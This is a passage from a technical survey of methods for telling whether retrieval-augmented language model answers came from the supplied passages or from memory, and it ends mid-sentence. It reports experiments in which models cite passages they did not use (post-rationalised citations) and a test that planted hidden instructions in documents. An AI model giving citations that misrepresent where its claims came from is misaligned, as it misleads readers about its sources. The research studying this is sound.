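| "Warsaw", passage says London | 0.55 | 0.88 | −0.47 | 2.39 | 0.28 |

The contract made "60" 18 times as probable, so without it the model would probably have answered something else. That is good evidence that the answer depended on the contract. It doesn't show that the contract supports the answer, which sentence was responsible, or even that its content mattered. For example, if an answer opens with "According to the text", the word "text" is much more likely when the prompt includes any text at all. Replacing the passage with an unrelated one, instead of deleting it, would control for this effect.

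The log ratio of 0.04 for "Warsaw" after the Warsaw passage shows that the model would very probably have given the same token without the passage. It doesn't show whether the model used the passage or its memory. Many other tokens have low ratios because grammar determines them, and some because they follow from earlier parts of the answer, which forced decoding leaves in place. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on a birth year in the document, but the model can work it out from the first sentence without the document.

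The last row matters most for detecting memory-based answers. The log ratio is negative because the passage made "Warsaw" less likely, but the model still gave that answer. The KL divergence is as high as for the contract because the passage moved a lot of probability towards London. KL divergence measures how much the passage changed the prediction, not whether it favoured the token the model chose, so a method that treats high divergence as reliance on the context would wrongly count this answer as context-based.

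### From sensitive tokens to passages

Sarti and colleagues built a two-stage method, PECoRe, on these comparisons. They designed it for machine translation, where the right pronoun may depend on an earlier sentence. It works as follows:

1. Score every token of the output with a measure such as the KL divergence.
2. Select the tokens that score at least one standard deviation above the average for that output.
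3. For each selected token, find the token the model would have written at that point without the context.
4. Calculate how sensitive the gap between the two is to each token of the context, and keep the context tokens with the highest scores.

Step 4 uses gradients, which measure how much an output would change after a tiny change to an input. In one version, the score of context token $j$ is

$$a_j = \left\lVert \nabla_{c_j}\big(p(y) - p(y')\big) \right\rVert$$

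where $c_j$ is that token's input vector, $y$ is the token the model wrote and $y'$ is the alternative from step 3. Both probabilities come from the run with context. The method needs two forward passes, plus one backward pass to get the gradients for each selected token.

Sarti and colleagues tested the first stage on 650 English sentences with French translations, in which people had marked the words that depended on context. KL matched or outperformed measures based only on the chosen token. A third kind of measure, the share of the gradient that fell on the context, did poorly, so how much a model uses its context overall is evidently a bad guide to which words depend on it.

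Their data also include many outputs that agreed with the context but did not depend on it. On one test set, a model fine-tuned to use context translated 83% of the ambiguous pronouns correctly, 58% only when it had the context and 25% with or without it. The researchers attribute the 25% to habits such as defaulting to the masculine.

The second stage sometimes found influences that readers would not consider support. In one translation, a score of "26-00" became "26:00", and PECoRe traced the colon to a kick-off time of "10:00" in the previous sentence.

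*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) turns PECoRe into MIRAGE, a citation tool for RAG. For each selected answer token, MIRAGE keeps either the top three context tokens or the top 5%, and cites the documents that contain them. On 1,144 examples in five languages, its best version agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time. An 11-billion-parameter entailment model, working from machine translations into English, agreed 84.2% of the time.

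The annotators, however, judged whether each document supported the answer. Agreement with them is evidence of good corroborative attribution, but a contributive method should sometimes disagree with them. In one case, an answer about overbooked flights mentioned the website Science ABC. MIRAGE cited two documents because both had "Science ABC" in their titles, although only one supported the claim. Qi and colleagues call this result counterintuitive, but it may be correct, since both titles could have made the model more likely to generate the name.

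### Deleting sentences

Gradients estimate the effect of a tiny change. One can also delete part of the context and measure the effect directly, but testing every combination is impossible, since even 20 sentences have more than a million subsets. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method, ContextCite, samples some of them:

1. Split the context into $d$ sentences.
2. Make $n$ shortened contexts, keeping each sentence with a probability of one half.
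3. Calculate the probability $f(v)$ of the original answer under each shortened context, where $v_j$ is 1 if sentence $j$ is present and 0 if not.
4. Fit a linear model to the results, and use its weights as the sentences' scores.

The linear model is

$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j$$

The left side is the logit of the probability, which suits a linear model better than the probability itself because it has no upper or lower limit. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This is appropriate because usually only a few sentences matter for any one statement. So few runs are enough for the same reason. In theory, the number required grows in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sentences.

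In practice, 32 forward passes were enough for ContextCite, including in one example with a 98-sentence text about Antarctica. Deleting the sentences it ranked highest lowered the answer's probability at least as much as deleting those chosen by attention, gradients or text similarity. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, another small model. Measuring this drop in probability tests contributive attribution, whereas measuring agreement with human annotators does not.

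Cohen-Wang and colleagues also hid instructions in documents to test whether ContextCite would find them. When the instructions changed the answer, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time. In one of the exceptions, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article on Tupper Lake, New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. The model refused even without the hidden instructions, so ContextCite was probably right.

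Deletion can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. An answer about John's travels would then become more likely, for reasons unrelated to what the deleted sentence contributed.

ARC-JSD, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, drops the linear model and deletes one sentence at a time. The score of sentence $c_i$ adds up the divergence over all the tokens of the answer:

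$$\text{score}(c_i) = \sum_j \text{JSD}\big(P_j(\text{full context}) \,\Vert\, P_j(\text{context without } c_i)\big)$$

$P_j$ is the model's distribution for the $j$th token. The method needs one forward pass for each sentence, plus one with the full context. Among the test sets, that means about six passes for TyDi QA, which has short contexts, and about 95 for MuSiQue, where questions require several facts. ContextCite with 32 passes therefore needs less computation on long contexts. Li and colleagues report that their method is up to three times as fast as earlier ones, but their formula for ContextCite's computation is based on a context with as many sentences as there are passes, so comparing the number of passes is safer.

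ARC-JSD's top-ranked sentence matched the one annotators had marked as evidence about 10.7% more often, on average, than the top choice of other methods. The researchers tested it mainly on four Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models with up to 9 billion parameters. JSD also did better than KL. The researchers attribute this to KL having no upper limit, which allows a few tokens with near-zero probability to dominate a sentence's score. In the answer "A mosquito has two wings", most of the divergence came from "two", the one word the question left open.

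### Scoring with a different model

ConSens, by Vankov, Ivanov and colleagues (2025), is the cheapest of these methods. It gives one score for the whole answer from two forward passes through a small model, Llama 3.2 1B, whichever model wrote the answer. It first drops function words and words that appear in the question, since the context is unlikely to affect them much. It then calculates the perplexity of the remaining words with the context ($P_C$) and without it ($P_E$, for empty). Here perplexity is the average of $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of each word. The score is

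$$\text{ConSens} = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-r}} - 1, \qquad r = \log \frac{P_E}{P_C}$$

which simplifies to $(P_E - P_C)/(P_E + P_C)$. It runs from −1 to 1.

In the researchers' example, the question is what David Baker is known for, and the answer is that he is a biochemist and computational biologist. Three words count:

| | "biochemist" | "computational" | "biologist" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
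| No context | 4,814 | 7,117 | 1.6 | 3,978 |
| Passage on Baker's work designing proteins | 264 | 294 | 1.7 | 186 |

The score is (3,978 − 186) / (3,978 + 186), or 0.91. A passage about a footballer called David Baker scored −0.94, and a nonsense sentence scored −0.10. Averaging $1/p$ gives low-probability words nearly all the influence, so "biologist" hardly affects the score here, and a single low-probability word could determine the score of a longer answer.

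Vankov and colleagues ran three tests. In the first, they compared answers that ChatGPT wrote with and without a Wikipedia excerpt (AUROC 0.92). In the second, they compared full abstracts with abstracts missing the two sentences the question was based on (0.93). In the third, they removed one of three retrieved documents at a time (0.88). A method that asks GPT-4 to check each point in the answer scored 0.92, 0.75 and 0.91 on the same tests.

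These results are good for a test that needs so little compute, but they don't establish whether the answering model used the passage. Suppose a large model recalls an obscure date from memory, and the passage happens to give the same date. The 1-billion-parameter scorer has never learned the date, so the passage greatly raises the probability the scorer gives it, and the answer gets a high score. In that case, ConSens measures how well the passage predicts the answer's text, which is closer to corroborative attribution. *AttriBoT* (2024), a paper on estimating the effects of deletion with less compute, found a related problem when a small model stood in for a large one. The smaller the stand-in, the less its attributions matched those of the large model.

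### When a deleted fact is still in the context

Deleting one passage has little effect if another passage states the same fact. Suppose two passages give the contract's notice period, and the probability of "60" is 0.90 with either or both of them and 0.05 with neither. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so a method that deletes one passage at a time would give both a score of zero, although the answer depends on them.

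ContextCite handles this case better, because some of its random contexts leave out both passages. The logit falls by 5.14 when both are missing, and a linear fit splits that equally, giving each passage a weight of about 2.57 before the LASSO penalty shrinks it. With five copies, each copy matters only when the other four are absent, so its weight drops to about 0.32. A random context omits all five only one time in 32, so 32 passes have a 36% chance of never removing the fact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues likewise expect the linear model to break down when many sources repeat the same information, and they suggest checking its predictions on a few held-out deletions.

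Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, measured how common the problem is in long documents with charts and tables. For 420 questions from two benchmarks, they had Claude mark every place that stated a required fact, and two people checked a sample. In one benchmark, 19.5% of the test questions had a copy of the fact outside the officially marked location. In the other, which provides 15 retrieved candidates with each question, a candidate other than the official one supplied a required fact in 28% of cases. The human checks suggest the true rates are above 30% in both. Retrieval makes copies more likely because a retriever selects passages for their relevance to the same question.

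They then hid the marked location and counted how many correct answers survived.

| Model | No copy, marked location hidden | Copy present, marked location hidden | Copy present, all locations hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.7% | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.4% | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3% | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 11.4% | 76.0% | 20.0% |

When there was a copy, 41–56% of the correct answers remained when only the marked location was hidden but disappeared when every location was hidden. A test that hid only the marked location would have wrongly counted these answers as independent of the document. The results for questions with copies rest on just 25 to 32 answers per model, but the differences are large. In three of the models, hiding the copies that software had found closed 78% of the gap between hiding one location and hiding them all.

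Some answers stayed the same even when every marked location was hidden, including more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's. These answers may have come from memory, from a copy that the annotators missed, or from a guess based on the rest of the document. Yuan and colleagues point out that when hiding every copy does change the answer, this shows only that the answer depended on the fact, not which copy the model read.

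Removing the entire context avoids the problem because no copy of the information remains. This can't show which passage the answer came from, but it is a useful check on low scores. If every passage scores near zero when removed on its own, but the answer's probability falls sharply when all of them are removed, the passages were redundant rather than unused.

### Turning a low score into a flag

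Using any of these methods to warn that an answer came from memory requires choosing a score below which the warning applies. The methods differ in how they set that threshold and in what they return when no passage affected the answer.

| Method | Threshold | Result when no passage mattered |
|---|---|---|
| PECoRe | One standard deviation above the output's own average | Usually still selects some tokens |
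| MIRAGE, standard | The same | Usually still cites something, though single sentences may get no citation |
| MIRAGE, calibrated | A fixed value fitted to human labels | Can leave the whole answer uncited |
| ContextCite | None built in | Weights at or near zero |
| ARC-JSD | 0.02 bits for every sentence | "No evidence passage was used" |
| ConSens | None built in | A score near or below zero |

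A threshold based on the answer's own average can't be used to flag which tokens the context affected. Suppose the five tokens of an answer have KL scores of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.06. The threshold is about 0.04, so the method selects the last token, although the context barely affected any of them. If every score were 100 times higher, the method would still select only the last token. It would miss the one with a score of 2, which is nearly as high as the score of "60" in the contract example.

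For the same reason, a sentence may go uncited only because other parts of the answer scored higher. In one example, the answer said that entering a code on a keypad *prevents* false alarms, but the document described using the code to stop an alarm that had already gone off. MIRAGE cited nothing for that sentence, which Qi and colleagues count as a success because the document doesn't support the claim. But if the model made the claim because it misread the document, MIRAGE should have cited the document.

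A fixed threshold avoids this problem but must be calibrated on answers known to come from either the retrieved sources or memory. Qi and colleagues calibrated theirs on 142 examples labeled for support, so their threshold separates answers by whether they are supported, not by where they came from.

Li and colleagues set ARC-JSD's threshold at 0.02 bits, roughly the level of background noise. If no passage scores above it, they conclude that the answer came from memory or that the retrieved passages were irrelevant, but duplicate passages could also keep the scores low. The threshold applies to a sum over tokens, so a 100-token answer with a negligible 0.001 bits at each token would score 0.1 and not be flagged. It is also unclear how to apply the threshold to the published scores, which must be on some other scale. In one example, the answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre" has a score of 41.86,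 but JSD can't exceed one bit per token and the answer has far fewer than 42 tokens.

Better thresholds would not make a low score less ambiguous. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested such methods on memory-based answers in *Cited but Unused*. The contrast at the disputed token did best, with an average AUROC of 0.79, but they concluded that even this measures the model's knowledge rather than what it used.

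## Can the source be identified when the text and the memory agree?

Most tests for the source of an answer work only when the passage and the model's memory disagree or when one of them is missing. In ordinary use, the passage often repeats a fact the model already knows, so either source could have produced the answer. We may not learn much about that case from these tests.

### Three models that give the same answer

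Suppose three models are given the passage "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" and all answer "Warsaw". The first doesn't have the fact in memory and takes the answer from the passage. The second has the fact in memory but still takes the answer from the passage. The third has the fact in memory and answers from there, without using the passage. The table shows what each would answer if we deleted the passage or changed "Warsaw" to "London".

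| Model | Original passage | Passage deleted | "Warsaw" changed to "London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the fact, reads it | Warsaw | A guess or no answer | London |
| Knows the fact, reads it anyway | Warsaw | Warsaw | London |
| Knows the fact, ignores the passage | Warsaw | Warsaw | Warsaw |

Deleting the passage can't distinguish the two models that know the fact, because it tests whether a model needed the passage, and neither did. The context contrast compares probabilities instead of answers. It helps only a little, because almost any text in front of a question shifts the probabilities slightly.

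Substitution, which changes the passage to contradict the model's memory, separates answers based on the passage from those based on memory. A model that knows a fact may still follow the passage. In Abbas and colleagues' substitution test, for example, Llama-3.1-8B made 371 context-based claims and 70 memory-based ones. But the contradiction may change how the model answers. A model might take its answers from any believable passage and fall back on memory only when it reads that London is the capital of Poland. The model would then appear to ignore passages in general. GPT-4o behaved somewhat like this when it accepted a document's dose of 45 mg but rejected 300 mg. Another model might answer from memory until something in the passage is unexpected, and then follow the passage. It would answer "London" after the substitution even though the passage had played no part in its original answer.

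A gentler edit avoids the contradiction by changing only how the passage words the answer. If the passage gives the capital's Polish name, "Warszawa", and the model answers an English question with "Warszawa", it probably took at least the wording from the passage. The fact itself may still have come from memory, because a model that recalled it may adopt the passage's spelling. An answer of "Warsaw" doesn't show that the model ignored the passage, since a model that read "Warszawa" may still write "Warsaw". Longpre and colleagues' alias substitutions were edits of this kind, although they were used to check whether editing a passage disturbs a model.

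Researchers who want examples with known sources usually avoid cases where the text and the memory agree, as Boer and colleagues did by making only one source available in each AttriWiki example. *Deciphering the Interplay of Parametric and Non-parametric Memory in Retrieval-augmented Language Models* (2024) is an exception. It studied ATLAS, a model with a built-in retriever. One experiment used only questions that ATLAS also answered correctly without its documents, and measured how much different internal states contributed to copying. The words naming the subject helped ATLAS determine whether a document was relevant. These effects are averages over many questions, so they don't show where any one answer came from.

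### Overdetermination and pre-emption

Philosophers have studied the same problem in general form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out David Lewis's 1973 theory that one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Deleting a passage and checking whether the answer changes applies this test, though Lewis knew that it misses some causes.

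In a standard example, two assassins take aim at a dictator. The first fires and kills him, and the second sees the first pull the trigger and holds fire. The first assassin caused the death, although the dictator would have died anyway. This is pre-emption, in which one cause acts and keeps a backup from acting. If both had fired and hit him at the same moment, each shot would have been enough to kill him, and the death would have been overdetermined. Lewis thought people have no clear judgement about the causes in cases of overdetermination, so he did not use them to test theories of causation.

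Both models that know the capital of Poland are cases of pre-emption. One takes the answer from the passage, with memory as the backup, and the other takes it from memory, with the passage as the backup. Removing sources does not reveal which one each model used. Suppose we could also erase the fact from both models, and that the model which had ignored the passage would now use it. The two models would then give the same results in all four conditions, because both would answer "Warsaw" with either source alone or with both, and neither would with no source.

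The model might also use both the passage and its memory. Suppose "Warsaw" trails its closest rival by 1 logit when the model uses neither, and each source it uses adds 4 logits to the score for "Warsaw". If the model uses only one source while the passage is present, it uses memory when we delete the passage.

| What acts when the passage is present | Lead with passage | Lead without passage |
|---|---|---|
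| Both sources | 7 | 3 |
| Only the passage | 3 | 3 |
| Only memory | 3 | 3 |

Against that rival, a logit lead of 3 gives "Warsaw" a probability of about 95%, and a lead of 7 gives it 99.9%. The answer is the same in all three cases. Measuring the logits identifies the case where both sources act, but it can't distinguish between the other two.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, applies these distinctions to neural networks. Earlier researchers had found pre-emption in language models, where backup attention heads take over when another head stops working. Mueller knew of no confirmed case of simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When one output has several causes, their effects usually add up, so each has some measurable effect, as in the first row of the table.

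Some evidence suggests that memory and context can be active at the same time. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) measured them along two separate directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rather than as opposite ends of one direction. Giving the model the full context strongly activated both. This counts against assuming that memory becomes inactive when a model reads a passage, but it doesn't prove that both contributed to the answer.

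"The source" is therefore not always well defined. When one source produces the answer and the other is only a backup, there is a fact about which one produced it, even if we can't find it. When both add to the answer's score, we can ask how much each added and whether each would have been enough alone, but there may be no further fact about which was the source. If memory added 4 and the passage added 2, memory contributed more, but calling the answer memory-based would hide the fact that the passage alone would still have put "Warsaw" ahead by 1. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) also points out that the line between the two kinds of case depends on which theory of causation is used.

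Lewis's later theory, from 2000, is closer to substitution. Under this theory, one event influences another if modest changes to the first would change whether, when or how the second happens. Suppose a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers obey the major because of his rank. They would have acted differently if the major had given a different order, but not if the sergeant had. In the same way, we can alter the passage and see whether the answer changes with it.

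Two objections to this theory also apply to substitution. The sergeant would have had influence if he had shouted a different order before the major spoke, so the theory needs a limit on how large a change counts. Substitution needs a similar limit, since a model might accept "Kraków" but reject "London". The theory also counts too many things as causes. A large dinner may slow a poison and change how the victim dies, but few people would call the dinner a cause of death. Likewise, a passage might change a model's answer from "Warsaw" to "Warsaw, on the Vistula" even though the model got "Warsaw" from memory.

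For some purposes, the cause of the original answer doesn't matter. For example, a company that plans to revise a document wants to know whether the model's answers will change with it, and can test that directly by substituting a realistic revision.

### Comparing the model's state with and without the document

*The Attribution Blind Spot* looks for an internal signal in the agreement case. Its researchers compare a model's hidden states, the vectors in its residual stream, in two runs:

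1. They run the model on a prompt that includes a document, and record the state at the last token in each of several layers.
2. They run it again without the document.
3. They subtract the second state from the first, which gives the displacement that the document caused.
4. They project each layer's displacement onto a direction, which reduces it to one number.
5. They train a classifier on these numbers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

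For layer $\ell$, with $h^c_\ell$ and $h^0_\ell$ as the states with and without the document, the number is

$$s_\ell = (h^c_\ell - h^0_\ell) \cdot v_\ell$$

The direction $v_\ell$ is the first principal component of the displacements, the direction along which they vary most. Finding it requires no labels. The main test used 250 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens for each model. Half were "members", which the researchers presumed were in the model's training data, and half were "non-members", which they presumed were not.

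The displacement distinguished the two groups of passages with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.95 across nine variants of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The best of three likelihood baselines, which use only the probabilities that the model assigns to the document's own text, reached 0.55 to 0.60. The displacement therefore reflects a difference between the groups that those baselines largely fail to detect.

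A second version uses labels to choose the direction, which is the difference between the average member displacement and the average non-member displacement. Its AUROC was 0.97 to 0.98 on three models, but this is probably too high because the researchers tested it on 250 passages that included the 100 labelled ones they used to calculate the direction. With thousands of dimensions and only 100 passages, such a direction would separate those passages well even if the labels were random.

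### Having seen a document is different from using memory

The researchers state that their method does not certify the source of any individual answer. A model trained on a document can answer from memory, but it may instead use the retrieved copy. If the document was not in the training data, the model may still have learned the fact from another text that was.

Suppose two of the three models learned the capital of Poland from a document that they later receive as context, and one reads it while the other ignores it. The document is a member for both, so the classifier gives both cases the same label and learns to separate them from the model that never saw the document. Deletion already makes nearly the same distinction. Neither method shows whether a model that had already learned the answer read the document or ignored it.

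Much of what these classifiers detect is also a property of the document and doesn't depend on comparing two runs. The researchers trained another classifier on the model's final-layer state when the model was given only the document and no task. Its average AUROC was 0.762, compared with 0.836 for the classifier trained on the displacement. It did better than the displacement classifier on both Llama models, while comparing the runs helped with Mistral and Qwen.

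Adding noise to whole blocks of layers lowered the displacement classifier's AUROC, by 0.26 to 0.41 when the noise was in the earliest layers. The researchers describe this as causal evidence, but they did not measure whether the noise changed where the model's answers came from. The result shows that those layers carry information the classifier needs.

### The two groups of passages come from different years

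The classifier may be detecting the document's age. The passages come from WikiMIA, a dataset that *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023) introduced to test membership inference, which means telling whether a model was trained on a given text. Members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and non-members were articles about events from 2023 onwards.

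Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that these groups are easy to tell apart without a language model. They trained a classifier only on which words each passage contained. It identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly accepting 5% of the non-members. The best published method that used a language model identified 43.2% at the same error rate. Checking only the dates mentioned in each passage identified 52.3%.

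*The Attribution Blind Spot* doesn't include a text-only classifier like this among its comparisons. Subtracting the run without the document doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes what the two runs share, such as the question, and leaves the effect of the document, including any recent dates and names in it.

For the Llama models, the labels may also be wrong. Shi and colleagues released WikiMIA in October 2023, and Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.1's training data, so Llama 3.1 may have trained on many of the passages labelled as unseen. *The Attribution Blind Spot* gives earlier dates for these passages, from February 2018 onwards, which would make this more likely. If the model saw both groups of passages in training, a classifier that separates them must be detecting something other than training exposure.

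On a second dataset, BookMIA, the method reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97, which the researchers take as evidence that it generalises. They describe the members and non-members as books inside and outside a training collection called Books3. But the non-members were first published in 2023, so this dataset is also split by date. Das and colleagues' word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.914 on BookMIA, and 0.803 when no author appeared in both its training and test sets.

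### What the controls rule out

The strongest control in *The Attribution Blind Spot* was for topic. It paired each member with the non-member whose text embedding was most similar, which raised the average similarity of the pairs from 0.32 to 0.51. The AUROC was still 0.921 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, 0.842 for Mistral-7B and 0.726 for Llama-3.1-8B. Compared with random pairs, it fell by 0.058 for Llama, hardly changed for Qwen and rose by 0.020 for Mistral.

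This is good evidence that broad differences in topic don't explain the result. A classifier for Mistral-7B that used only the size of the displacement fell from 0.929 to 0.580 under the same control, so the control was strict enough to expose a weaker measure. But the matched non-members still came from later years. Reports of a 2010 election and a 2023 election share a topic but contain different dates and names. To rule out age as an explanation, the researchers would also need to match the passages by date.

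Two other controls also fail to separate the effect of training from that of the documents' dates. When the researchers shuffled the labels, the AUROC fell to about 0.50, so the classifier was not just fitting noise. But shuffling breaks the labels' link with both the dates and training. Changing the prompt's wording made little difference, but it also left the documents unchanged.

The signal disappeared on MIMIR, a benchmark from *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024), where the AUROC on Wikipedia passages was between 0.485 and 0.552. *The Attribution Blind Spot* attributes this to members and non-members coming from different collections, but that would normally make them easier to separate. That paper's own appendix describes both groups as Wikipedia articles, which matches Duan and colleagues' account. They drew members from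 the training part of the Pile, a large public text collection, and non-members from the test part, within the same domain.

The simplest explanation is that the method stopped working when the two groups no longer differed in age. But MIMIR's labels describe what models trained on the Pile have seen, and Duan and colleagues used them mainly for the Pythia models. Llama, Mistral and Qwen may have been trained on articles from both groups, in which case even a perfect membership detector would score about 0.5. So the MIMIR result doesn't support the method, but it doesn't prove that the method can't detect membership either.

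### What a fairer test would need

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that measuring how well a membership test works requires non-members from the same distribution as the members. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, found such non-members by using models whose developers publish the training data, the order in which the model saw it, and copies of the model saved during training. Because the order is random, text the model saw before a copy was saved should differ from text it saw later only in whether that copy had seen it.

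For Pythia, classifiers given only the text scored between 0.490 and 0.505 on this split, so the split passes the check that WikiMIA fails. Six existing membership tests did no better than guessing on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that training can still leave a detectable trace, using tests that train extra models for comparison and need much more computation. Running the displacement method on Wang and colleagues' split would show whether the method detects training or only the age of the text.

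Even a good result there would not show whether the model used the document. For example, the researchers' prototype auditing tool flags a document when the displacement is unusually far from average. It can do this before the model has written an answer, when there is nothing yet to trace to a source.

Researchers could also make the substitution inside the network. They would run the model on the Warsaw passage, but replace the outputs of the heads that copy from the text with those heads' outputs from a run on the London passage. If the answer changed to "London", that would suggest the original answer had depended on those heads. This could distinguish some models that use the passage from models that ignore it, while keeping the tested prompt free of contradiction. The test would be imperfect, because later layers would receive conflicting information and backup heads might restore "Warsaw".

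## Can cited answers that ignored their sources be flagged?

Many RAG systems put a citation after each claim, and readers may assume it shows where the claim came from. But the model generates the citation along with the rest of its text, so it can cite a source for a claim that came from memory. If the cited passage agrees with the claim, reading the passage won't reveal this. Researchers have measured how often this happens in several models and tested ways to detect it. The best detector so far does better than guessing, but most of its warnings would be false.

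### Correct citations and faithful citations

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation correct if the cited document supports the claim (corroborative attribution). They call it faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the claim (contributive attribution).

In their example, a model has two documents, "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and "Berlin has the best night-life", and answers that the capital is Berlin. Citing the first document is correct however the model got its answer, but it is faithful only if the model used that document to answer. If the model answered from memory and then looked for a document that agreed, the citation is post-rationalised. If it looked only for the word "Berlin", it might cite the second document, and that citation would be both post-rationalised and wrong.

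Some systems write an answer and only then search for documents to support it, so their citations can't be faithful. Wallat and colleagues studied Cohere's Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model whose citations have a better chance of being faithful. It was specially trained to answer from documents and has them in its context when it writes the answer.

### Planting an answer in an irrelevant passage

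If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to the context should not change it as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions:

1. Command R+ answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and adds citations.
2. The researchers take a short phrase that carries a citation and append it to a different passage.
3. The model answers again with the altered passage in its context.
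4. If the phrase reappears in the answer, they check whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

The researchers asked the model who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model gave the same answer and cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

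| Where the researchers planted the phrase | Answers that repeated it | Cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for another question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% that Wallat and colleagues report is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, in passages that the model already considered relevant and that the researchers had altered to attract one. They summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the experiment did not measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are post-rationalised. In the *Rocky* example, the two original citations may have been faithful.

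The longer version of the paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), checks whether the altered passages were really useless by giving the model only the altered passage and asking the question again. In the group with the 57% rate, the model still produced the phrase in 57 of 273 cases, compared with 111 when it had the passages it originally cited. It may have recalled the answer or taken the planted words as a hint. If it took the hint, the passage influenced the answer without supporting it.

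In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a control in which they planted nothing. They also required exactly one citation per sentence, so a citation to the altered passage had to replace the original one. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model then cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

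When the words were planted in passages that the retriever had returned but the model hadn't cited, the citation moved to them in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and in 2.9% on a set that used other web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the model, the planted phrases and the scoring also differed.

The control matters because a high citation rate may not show that the planted words had any effect. Khan and Bhuyan also planted words in passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. When they counted any citation of such a passage, the rate was 79–90%, but it was 100% without the planted words because they had chosen passages that the model already cited. When they counted only citations for the claim in question, the rate was 11–20%, compared with almost zero in the control.

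Training a model to find correct answers did not make its citations more reliable. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct final answers. None was significantly better than the original model, and one was 3 percentage points worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected an improvement of 7 points or more, but Khan and Bhuyan gave the agents fixed passages, whereas in training the agents had searched for their own.

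These experiments show that matching words can determine which passage a model cites, but they don't show that the answer came from memory. The article on Ledger was in the context both times, so the model may have taken the answer from it before citing the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the planted passage contains the words of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages might cite it because of that instruction.

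### How one model decides whether to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the parts that control whether it adds a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. They told the model in the prompt to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. At the position just after the answer, they took the logit of an opening bracket, which begins a citation, and subtracted the logit of a full stop, which ends the sentence without one. They then patched activations from one run into the other and measured how much of the logit difference this restored.

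Whether the model cited the document depended on many attention heads and feed-forward layers. The process began with the name "Uganda", which appears in both the document and the question. The question had the same wording in both runs, but copying the model's state at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or remove the citation. Disrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite, whereas restoring any one head typically brought back only 10–30%.

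The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on matching names between the document and the question, perhaps in a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. But the relevant documents both named the subject and gave the answer, while the unrelated ones did neither, so the evidence doesn't fully separate the effects of these two differences. Testing a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would help. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't tell how much that process overlaps with name matching.

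Their interventions are better evidence that the processes are partly separate. Strengthening the components that favour citation by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected accuracy. Weakening another set to 60% of its normal strength removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy. If a citation can be added or removed without changing the answer, it is weak evidence of how the model reached that answer.

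### Changing a number and asking again

To estimate how many citable claims come from memory, Abbas and colleagues used counterfactual substitution in *Cited but Unused*. Their procedure was as follows:

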